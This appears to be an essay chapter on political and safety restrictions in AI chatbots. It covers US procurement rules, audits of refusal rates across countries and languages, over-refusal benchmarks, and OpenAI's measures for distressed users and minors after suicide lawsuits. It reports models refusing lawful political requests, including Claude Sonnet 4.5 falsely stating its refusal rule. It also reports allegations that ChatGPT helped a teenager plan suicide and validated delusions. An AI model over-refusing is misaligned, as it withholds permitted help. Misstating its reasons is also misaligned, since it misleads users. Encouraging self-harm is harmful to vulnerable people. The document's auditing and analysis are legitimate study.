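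Bailey had earlier represented Missouri in a lawsuit that accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19. FIRE points out that he was now applying similar pressure. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is a matter of opinion, so treating it like a false claim about a product would let an attorney general punish almost any political judgment.

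FIRE's example is a threat against a private company over what it tells the public. Trump's order concerns what the government buys, and the White House text relies on that difference. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This argument is strong, though limited. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about pensions may reasonably insist that the chatbot not campaign for a party, just as it may with its staff, and a supplier that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else.

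But the administration also wanted to influence the AI that people outside the government use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says the president is protecting "Americans" from biased answers, without limiting this to federal agencies. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump encouraging "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology" when he signed the order.

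A large buyer can have this influence without threatening anyone. The budget office's guidance bans no particular model, but Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls it the government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is the world's largest buyer. Whether the guidance changes what the public uses depends on engineering. A developer can give a government version different hidden instructions at little cost and leave the public product unchanged. If the slant comes from training, a second model would be expensive, so the developer may prefer to change the one everybody uses. If a company announced that it had altered its public chatbot to satisfy federal buyers, that would show the order was working as regulation.

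Some Republicans want to outlaw official pressure on AI companies altogether. In June 2026, Representative Harriet Hageman introduced a bill that would let citizens sue federal employees who "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI provider to suppress or alter answers because of their viewpoint. Her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026) cites Trump's order in support of the bill. Read literally, though, the bill might also apply to a purchasing officer who withholds payment until a supplier removes a viewpoint the order calls a dogma.

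## Audits of what chatbots refuse to say

Since 2024, researchers have audited chatbots by sending the same requests to several of them and counting the refusals, which provides better evidence than a single user's screenshot. The audits have found that chatbots often refuse lawful political requests, and that some American models are more willing to criticise Donald Trump than Xi Jinping. It is much harder to tell from the audits whether anyone wanted that result.

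### Six chatbots and a human rights treaty

In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, written for The Future of Free Speech, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) audited ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Inflection's Pi, Cohere's Coral and a chatbot from AI21 Labs. They first examined the six companies' usage policies as of January 2024, focusing on the rules about misinformation and hate speech.

They compared these rules with Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Article 19 allows a government to restrict speech only if the rule is clear enough for people to know how to obey it, serves one of a few listed aims (such as protecting other people's rights or public order), and restricts speech no more than that aim requires. The treaty doesn't bind companies, and the two researchers accept that companies have their own freedom of expression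 and commercial interests. They used the treaty as a standard because 173 countries have ratified it.

None of the six policies met the standard. Inflection banned content that "may spread misinformation" without defining the word. Cohere defined it, but its definition specifically covered false claims about government policies and public figures, which could protect an official version of events. Anthropic's hate-speech rule listed the groups it protected and then added "any other identifying trait". The researchers also warned that vague rules make a company easier to pressure, because it has no clear text to cite when an official asks it to block something.

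A vague policy doesn't show what a chatbot will refuse, so the researchers also sent each chatbot 28 prompts, once each. In ten, they asked for the arguments people make for a controversial view, and in 18, they asked for a Facebook post defending one. The subjects included abortion, transgender athletes, the origin of COVID-19 and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. They chose prompts that would not produce illegal content. They left Coral out of the results because it often argued the opposite of what they had asked for.

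| Chatbot in January 2024 | Arguments refused (of 10) | Posts refused (of 18) | Share of all prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI21 Labs' chat | 0 | 2 | 7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0 | 8 | 29% |
| Gemini | 3 | 12 | 54% |
| Pi | 0 | 15 | 54% |
| Claude 2 | 0 | 18 | 64% |

Together, the five chatbots refused 41 percent of the prompts. The count was lenient, since an answer passed even if most of it rebutted the view in question. Pi, for example, used 55 words to explain the case against transgender women in women's tournaments and 92 to argue against it.

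Four of the five chatbots would write a post supporting transgender women's participation but not one opposing it, and the same four would write a post against banning abortion but not one for a ban. Claude, the fifth, refused every post, which made it both the most restrictive and the most even-handed. AI21's chatbot refused only two posts, both taking the conservative side. Auditors can't judge one-sidedness from a refusal rate unless they request posts on both sides of an issue.

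ChatGPT's refusals were also a poor match for OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI's tool for checking whether a text complies with its usage policies flagged only one of the 28 prompts, but ChatGPT refused eight. Its training probably caused this over-refusal.

These 2024 figures are out of date, and they were never precise because they came from 28 prompts sent once. The Future of Free Speech found some models more open in an April 2025 update, according to its report *That Violates My Policies* (2025). An article published by FIRE reports that refusals fell from over 40 percent to about 25 percent when The Future of Free Speech repeated its tests. (The article gives the 2024 total as 268 prompts, but 28 prompts for each of six chatbots make 168.) By October 2025 the audit covered eight chatbots and ranked the AI laws of six jurisdictions, according to the group's *New Report* (2025). Part of the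 drop in refusals may come from testing different products, but its size fits the common complaint in 2024 that companies had made their chatbots too timid.

### Protest flyers for ten countries

The largest audit of political refusals is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Meta set up the Board to rule on disputes about posts on its platforms, and funds it through a trust that Meta doesn't control. The Board tested ten models, including one from Meta, and says that Meta had no part in the research.

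In March 2026 the Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for criticism of a leader or institution, as a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

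Each request named one of ten countries or territories. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish people for criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States either have no laws against such criticism or hardly enforce them. The requests for each place covered four targets (an office, a named leader, an institution and the government as a whole), and the Board repeated every prompt five times. It made 14,000 requests in total, of which 13,524 produced a usable response.

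The models refused 34 percent of requests for criticism of countries that punish such criticism, compared with 14 percent for other countries. They refused 41 percent of requests for opinions about each group. Refusal rates for requests involving violence were also similar, at 92 percent for the restrictive countries and 94 percent for the rest.

The averages hide large differences between models. This table covers eight of the ten.

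| Model | Criticism refused, free countries | Criticism refused, restrictive countries | Violent requests refused, all countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | over 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | over 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | over 97% |
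| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | over 97% |

The Board shortens some of these names, so its "Claude Sonnet 4" is Sonnet 4.5. That model had done well on Anthropic's own even-handedness test, which compared political positions rather than rulers.

Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused a flyer against Turkey's president, it said its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", which was false. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer about the Thai king, citing Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarch. Llama 4 Maverick answered a request about Xi by saying such material could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

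The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* quotes the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, describing "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders". The Board sent its requests for flyers from Australia, where such flyers would be legal. It gives the example of someone in Brisbane who wants to protest against events in China.

That example doesn't quite match the test. The flyer prompt stated that there was a protest in the country concerned and didn't mention Australia. Read literally, it implied that someone would hand out the flyers in Bangkok, where they could go to prison for it. Refusing may still be the wrong response, since people who protest under such laws usually understand the risk better than a chatbot does. But concern for the protester's safety is a more respectable reason to refuse than obedience to the king, and the test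 can't distinguish between the two. This objection applies less to the limericks, because their prompt didn't mention a protest. Models refused to write limericks less often than flyers, though in most models the gap between the two groups of countries remained.

### Three causes with the same result

The Board suggests several possible causes. A model may absorb a bias from its training text, in which criticism of some rulers is scarce or often appears next to words like "illegal". Later training that teaches a model a general caution about endangering people may, as a side effect, make it refuse more often where protest is dangerous. Or a company may have restricted the model deliberately, because it feared lawsuits or a government had pressured it.

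All of these would produce more refusals for countries that jail their critics, and the Board could observe only the answers. The five restrictive countries it chose have harsh speech laws, but protest is also risky there, so the comparison also can't show whether the law or the danger led to the extra refusals. With only ten countries, the size of the effect is uncertain too. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries, with a plausible range from under 3 to 27.

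Two results fit poorly with the idea that models simply apply local law. Turkey punishes insults to its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against him that the Board requested. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for criticism there, against 7.5 percent for the other four free countries. The models may have learned to treat anything connected with China's claim to Taiwan as delicate. (The Board's breakdown for Taiwan has to be read with care, because its rows for Gemini and DeepSeek contradict the rates given in its text and appear to be swapped.)

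Researchers could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. They could specify that the protest is in Brisbane, or add countries where protest is dangerous but criticism is legal. For models that anyone can download, they could compare a version from before safety training with the finished one. If the gap appeared only in the finished version, the training text alone would not explain it.

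The companies haven't helped explain the pattern. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reported for the Associated Press that several did not immediately reply to questions about the study. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, received no comment from Meta and no response from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

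### The same question in two languages

The Board asked all its questions in English and mainly counted refusals. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied an effect that counting refusals would miss, in which a chatbot answers but its answer depends on the language of the question. In an example Tang gives, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, it replied that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition of democracy.

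The paper, published in *Nature* in May 2026, describes how this can happen without anyone at OpenAI deciding on it. China's government controls much of what its news media publish, and different outlets often carry the same scripted text. That text ends up on the web, where developers collect training material. According to Osmonbekov, the researchers found more than three million Chinese-language documents of interest in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. They also gave commercial models the beginnings of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, and the models could complete between 3 and nearly 10 percent of the phrases.

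If a model can complete a phrase, it was probably trained on the text, but this doesn't show that the text changed its answers. To test that, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. In nearly 80 percent of comparisons, the retrained model's answer was more favorable to Beijing than the original's. After 64,000 examples, the retrained model described China as democratic, while the original had called China an autocracy.

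The researchers could not retrain the commercial models, so they asked each one the same political questions in Chinese and English. If language made no difference, the Chinese answer would be more favourable in about half of the pairs.

| Model | Pairs in which the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
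| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

This comparison alone proves little about state media, because Chinese and English text differ in many ways, including what ordinary people choose to write. The researchers therefore repeated it for 37 countries with 6,051 prompts. The less press freedom a country had, the more flattering the answers about it tended to be in its main language. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press also differ from others in many other ways. But the retraining experiment shows that state-scripted text can cause the effect, at least in one model trained on a high concentration of it.

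These were models from 2023 and 2024. When the researchers repeated the audits with newer ones, every model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models had also memorised more of the scripted phrases.

State media can influence chatbots without intending to, because AI developers copy articles that it wrote for human readers. The researchers found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expect that some will, now that it looks possible. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning specialist who was not involved in the research, told the Associated Press that developers could stop treating thousands of copies of one official story as thousands of independent voices. That would be an ordinary improvement in data quality and would not require a political rule for the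 chatbot.

### Rules that do require political refusals

The Chinese government openly requires chatbots to restrict political content, and it uses the language of safety in its rules. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service to the public. According to the authorities, 238 services completed this process in 2024.

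The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces these rules, and its inspectors test how models respond to politically sensitive questions. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported as an achievement that companies had become better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". The same filter handles both kinds of content.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. They drew the subjects from censored social media posts, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

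The Chinese models also gave more evasive or false answers, which a count of refusals doesn't include. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A user who didn't know who Liu was would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. An ordinary error could also have produced that answer, so the pattern across all the questions is better evidence than any single reply.

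Pan and Xu checked whether something other than regulation could explain the gap. If the cause were censored training text, the Chinese models should refuse far less in English than in Chinese. They refused somewhat less, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the cause were weaker technology or different customers, the gap should also appear on harmless questions, but it shrank considerably on the 30 least sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Measures took effect. That fits the theory that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness equally well. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

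Even here, we know about the intention from the published law and the regulator's own reports, not from the transcripts. In the transcripts, ChatGLM apologises that, as an AI assistant, it can only provide objective information. Gemini 3 Pro gave the Oversight Board much the same excuse for refusing to write a flyer against Xi, calling itself a "neutral AI assistant".

### Counting both kinds of mistake

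The political audits measure refusals of requests that their designers consider legitimate, so a chatbot that answers everything would get a perfect score. Safety researchers also need to know whether a model refuses what it should, but a test with only dangerous requests would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refuses everything.

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts, many of which contain an alarming word, and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. A model should explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, but not how to kill a person. Llama 2, one of the first models tested, refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright, apparently because it had learned to react to words more than to their meaning.

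XSTest is small because people wrote it by hand. Justin Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench in 2024 by having a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them into requests that only sound harmful. Other models removed any that still seemed dangerous. OR-Bench has 80,000 of these prompts, including about 1,000 especially difficult ones, plus 600 that really are harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. FalseReject, a 2025 successor, covers 44 categories of sensitive subject and found that over-refusal persisted across the 29 models tested. Developers can train on public prompts, which may partly explain an improved score on any of these tests.

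An invented example shows why both numbers are necessary. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that sound similar.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot A | 95 | 40 |
| Chatbot B | 60 | 5 |

A company selling B could truthfully advertise that B refuses one-eighth as many harmless requests as A, without mentioning that B also answers eight times as many harmful ones (40, compared with 5 for A). The company selling A could advertise its safety just as selectively.

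Which chatbot is better depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they do. If only 100 of 10,000 such requests are harmful, A would refuse 35 more of the harmful ones than B, but also 3,465 more of the harmless ones, or 99 for each extra harmful request stopped. That would be clearly unreasonable for blocking rude limericks, but perhaps reasonable for blocking instructions for a biological weapon. The same arithmetic applies to the false positives of a safety classifier.

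The Oversight Board's results allow a rough comparison of this kind for models from 2025 and 2026. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused to criticise a leader, but they also refused the fewest violent requests, 73 and 72 percent. Sonnet 4.5 refused over 97 percent of the violent requests, along with many of the peaceful ones. These three models seem to fit the trade-off that OR-Bench found, but Gemini 3 Pro does not. It refused 96 percent of the violent requests and only 1 percent of peaceful criticism of free countries, so a model can block violent requests and still allow peaceful criticism when the leader is Trump or King Charles. Its 30 percent refusal rate for the restrictive countries was therefore evidently not necessary for blocking violent requests.

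Somebody still has to decide which requests are harmful. Gemini 3 Flash answered some of the Board's requests by drawing on philosophers' centuries-old debate about tyrannicide. Classifying those answers as either failures or successes requires a judgement about speech.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as a refusal. The Board counted a limerick that contained no criticism as a refusal. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accepted answers that were mostly rebuttal, and Pan and Xu searched short replies for particular phrases. Comparing the 41 percent from January 2024 with the 34 percent from March 2026 therefore can't show whether chatbots in general became more open. That would require repeating a test with the same prompts and definition of refusal.

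### Why refusals say little about intent

A refusal has the same effect on the user whatever its cause. Someone who asked Sonnet 4.5 for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince in March 2026 didn't get one, and products built on the model may refuse the same request without their makers knowing it. Refusal data can show such refusals and whether the user had an alternative, which in this case was Grok or Gemini 3 Flash.

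Officials and commentators often infer intent from such an effect alone. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that "surreptitiously" train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls that premise speculative and contrasts it with the problem the Board measured. Board member Nicolas Suzor is more careful than the commission. He writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models are "somehow reflecting" the restrictions of repressive countries. The word "somehow" is accurate, because the Board doesn't know how those restrictions came to affect the models.

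DeepSeek's results show that refusal rates reveal little. Its developer is subject to China's rules and Meta and Google are not, yet DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro each refused 30 percent of the Board's requests for criticism of the restrictive countries. The opinions the models gave were more informative. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered all 60 opinion questions about China and sided with the Chinese government every time. But it also sided with the Cambodian government in 61 percent of its answers about Cambodia, whose laws don't bind DeepSeek, so even one-sided answers are not clear evidence of legal compulsion.

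Evidence of a Western company's intent would have to come from internal emails, a government request, or instructions to the people who rate answers. The Board wants AI companies to publish the government requests that affect their models, as Google does for its search engine, and to tell users when a law or company policy is the reason for a refusal. The company, not the model, would have to write that notice. Sonnet 4.5's refusals already included a stated reason, which was that it never makes flyers against world leaders.

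## ChatGPT's limits for distressed users and minors

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious with people who seemed suicidal or might be under 18. Its reason was more concrete than those behind most of the refusals in the political audits, because families had gone to court over deaths. But the company has to guess who these users are, and when it guesses wrong, it restricts adults who don't need the protection.

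### The Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their son Adam, who had killed himself that year at 16. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) summarises his parents' allegation that the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan his death.

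The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven legal claims, including that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI failed to warn people about it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's claim that OpenAI could already detect and stop unwanted conversations, as it did with requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to do so for self-harm. The family is accusing OpenAI of restricting too little where lives were at stake, which is almost the reverse of the charge that safety is a pretext for controlling content.

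Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed his "misuse" of it. The company said that its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide, that Adam had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that he had told ChatGPT that people ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. Both sides say the chat logs support them, but the public can't read the full logs. Whether or not the terms hold up in court, they are a poor safety measure, since a contract clause is unlikely to stop a suicidal teenager.

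### How many users are in distress

Two months after the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of distress each week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the percentages convert to the following numbers of people.

| What the conversations suggest | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
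| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially. The main difficulty is that the signs are so rare. Suppose 1.2 million people really are planning suicide, and a detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 1.08 million people correctly and about 800,000 wrongly. The estimate could also be too low, because some people never tell a chatbot their plans.

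The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anybody suicidal. Any product with 800 million users would have many in distress, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use chatbots. But the case for acting doesn't depend on an exact number, because even a fifth of the estimate for suicidal planning would be 240,000 people a week.

### What OpenAI changed

In September 2025, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages from the model a user had chosen to one it considered safer. ChatGPT doesn't ask permission, and the user sees an ordinary reply, perhaps in a different tone. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said at the time that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. Routing requires an automatic reading of the conversation but no new personal data. Anthropic's fallback in Claude Fable 5 also changes the model, but for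 biology and cybersecurity questions.

OpenAI added parental controls at the end of that month. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as voice and image generation. The teenager also gets stricter content limits. If OpenAI's systems detect signs of self-harm and a reviewer agrees, the parent may receive an alert, though parents can't normally read the conversations. The controls therefore depend on OpenAI knowing who the parent is and how to reach them. They also depend on the teenager's cooperation, since a teenager can refuse the link or open another account.

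In January 2026, OpenAI introduced age prediction in most of the world, which works without a parent's involvement. The system examines the topics a person often discusses, the times and frequency of use, and the age of the account, according to an October update to OpenAI's support page described in IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). It can override the date of birth a user gave. Users it classifies as minors get a version with less violence, sex and romantic role-play, and less material that promotes extreme dieting. In August 2026, OpenAI turned this version into a separate product for teenagers, which also avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

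An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can appeal by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users and the system mistook even 1 percent of them for teenagers, 7 million adults would have to choose between the teenagers' version and an identity check.

OpenAI's staff also review some conversations. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that its systems send conversations about harming other people to a small team that can close accounts and, if the threat is imminent, contact the police. It said it was not reporting self-harm to the police, out of respect for privacy. The user sees no sign of the review unless the team acts. This is the most intrusive of the measures because staff read what the user may have believed was private.

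Human reviewers also make mistakes, including one that may have been serious. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that in August 2025 an automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed it, and that a staff member reviewed the account the next day, decided the closure was a mistake and restored it. She says the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced charges including communicating bomb threats.

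In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to suspend the man's account temporarily. According to *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech*, a Gold Report newsletter that sided with the company, OpenAI objected that a court was restricting a person's access to speech. The newsletter adds that the man had no chance to be heard.

### Adults who felt treated as children

Many adults disliked the changes. Subscribers who had paid to keep GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner, complained that whenever a conversation became emotional, OpenAI switched them to another model without asking. They felt the company was treating adults as patients or children. Divya (2025), in *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026*, reports growing frustration with the newer models' restrictions and says many users found GPT-4o more natural and expressive.

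The objection about consent is sound. Someone who chooses a model and pays for it should at least see a notice when another model answers, and showing one would not put a suicidal user at risk. The objection about tone is harder to satisfy, because the warmth that some people missed is close to what others blame for deaths. According to the stalking victim's complaint, GPT-4o validated whatever delusion a user brought to it. A model can be warm without being so agreeable, but a user who enjoys the agreement may find a less agreeable model cold.

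Age checks raise privacy objections. To find minors, OpenAI has to analyse every user's habits, including those of adults who never asked for adult content. An appeal links a face or passport to an account that may hold years of conversations about illness, sex or work. OpenAI passes the check to Persona, so another company handles that data. Discord, a chat service, illustrated the risk in October 2025 when it said a breach at a contractor may have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals.

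Altman conceded in September 2025 that asking adults for identification compromised their privacy, but said he thought the tradeoff was worth it. OpenAI also faces state lawsuits, described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), that accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. Identifying more of those children requires collecting more data about all users.

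### What became of adult mode

On 14 October 2025, Altman acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without mental health problems. He promised to "treat adult users like adults", and said the company would allow erotica for verified adults in December. That month, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, postponed the change to the first quarter of 2026.

Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction in ChatGPT ahead of Adult Mode release* (2026) presented age prediction as preparation for adult content, and noted that OpenAI was also starting to show advertisements to raise revenue. The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age* said adult mode would allow erotica, violent scenes and discussion of some restricted subjects, but not deepfakes or sexual content made without a person's consent.

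After repeated delays, ChatGPT's adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and the chatbot still applied its old limits to requests for erotica.

So adults got the age checks without the freedom that was supposed to come with them. Until January 2026, OpenAI could justify the delay by saying it had no good way to tell adults from children. That reason is now weaker, at least for people who have proved their age to Persona. Other possible reasons include errors in age prediction, concern for the brand and fear of more lawsuits. None of these would be a plan to control opinion, but OpenAI should explain why it is keeping the restriction now that its stated reason has weakened.

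The plan also counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted to censor erotica in the first place. Competitors already offered it, and Divya reports that OpenAI expected to limit adult mode to paying subscribers, so the company would have made money by relaxing the restriction.

### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts governments, not private companies, so an adult whom OpenAI moves to another model has no free-speech claim against it. But a court that makes a company pay for what its chatbot wrote is exercising government power. If the chatbot's output counts as speech, many of these lawsuits may fail, and OpenAI would have less reason to restrict that output.

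In an early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage of the case. She did let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, Associated Press).

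The free-speech group FIRE asked the judge to let a higher court review the question immediately. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues as follows.

1. Nobody claims that a chatbot has rights of its own. The rights belong to the developers, who shape its answers through training, and to the users, who shape them through what they write.
2. Arranging words into an intelligible message is speech, whatever technology does it, and the Constitution protects the making of speech as well as the finished text.
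3. If chatbot output were not speech, the government could decide what chatbots may tell people, with almost no constitutional limit.
4. Courts have long rejected lawsuits over harmful ideas in books, music, games and broadcasts.

The third point is the best reason to worry about the judge's order. A state that could freely ban chatbots from discussing suicide could also ban them from discussing abortion. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) also defends treating chatbot output as speech, because the alternative is to let the government determine the answers.

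The fourth point is weaker. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* gives two of the precedents. In one, two people needed liver transplants after trusting a published mushroom guide, and the court refused to hold the publisher liable. In the other, a mother who blamed her son's suicide on the game Dungeons & Dragons lost her lawsuit. These cases fit a chatbot that gives wrong information about mushrooms better than they fit the Raines' allegations. Unlike a book, which has the same text for every reader, a chatbot can respond when a user describes a plan to die, and its maker can train it to respond differently. FIRE grants that AI systems have several functions and that the First Amendment may not apply to all of them in the same way.

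No higher court ruled on the question in the Florida case. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

Other plaintiffs have since tried to avoid the question by suing over a product's design. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, reasoning that liability for harmful design features differs from liability for content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that people suing AI companies will copy this approach, but Meta expects an appeal court to overturn the ruling. The distinction is also harder to draw for a chatbot. An alert to parents is clearly a design feature,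 but a tendency to agree with the user is a design choice that appears only in the chatbot's sentences, which are content.

Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, reports that in October 2026 a widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University was asking a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting. The same day, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, following one Florida had filed in June. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states mainly accuse the company of promising safety it didn't deliver. That claim also partly avoids the speech question, because it concerns what OpenAI told its customers, and the law has long allowed states to punish misleading advertising.

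FIRE predicts that broad liability would make developers block whole subjects, since nobody can review every sentence a chatbot writes. There is some evidence for this in 2025, when OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's limits within weeks of the Raine lawsuit. But legislators were also acting. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that in October 2025 California required chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit sexually explicit material shown to minors.

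### Whether the measures reduced harm

The main evidence comes from OpenAI and covers ChatGPT's answers, not their effects on users. The company compared an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with earlier models by estimating the drop in unsatisfactory answers in ordinary use, asking clinicians to judge answers to difficult conversations, and running automated tests.

| Subject | Fall in unsatisfactory answers, ordinary use | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Satisfactory answers in automated tests, before and after |
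| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive because the clinicians had relevant training, though OpenAI recruited them and wrote the definitions. They agreed with one another in only 71 to 77 percent of cases, so part of any score depends on who gave it. They also found smaller improvements than the automated tests did. For psychosis, the automated result implies that unsatisfactory answers fell from 73 to 8 percent, a drop of about 89 percent, while the clinicians found a drop of 39 percent. The comparisons used different earlier models, which may explain much of the gap.

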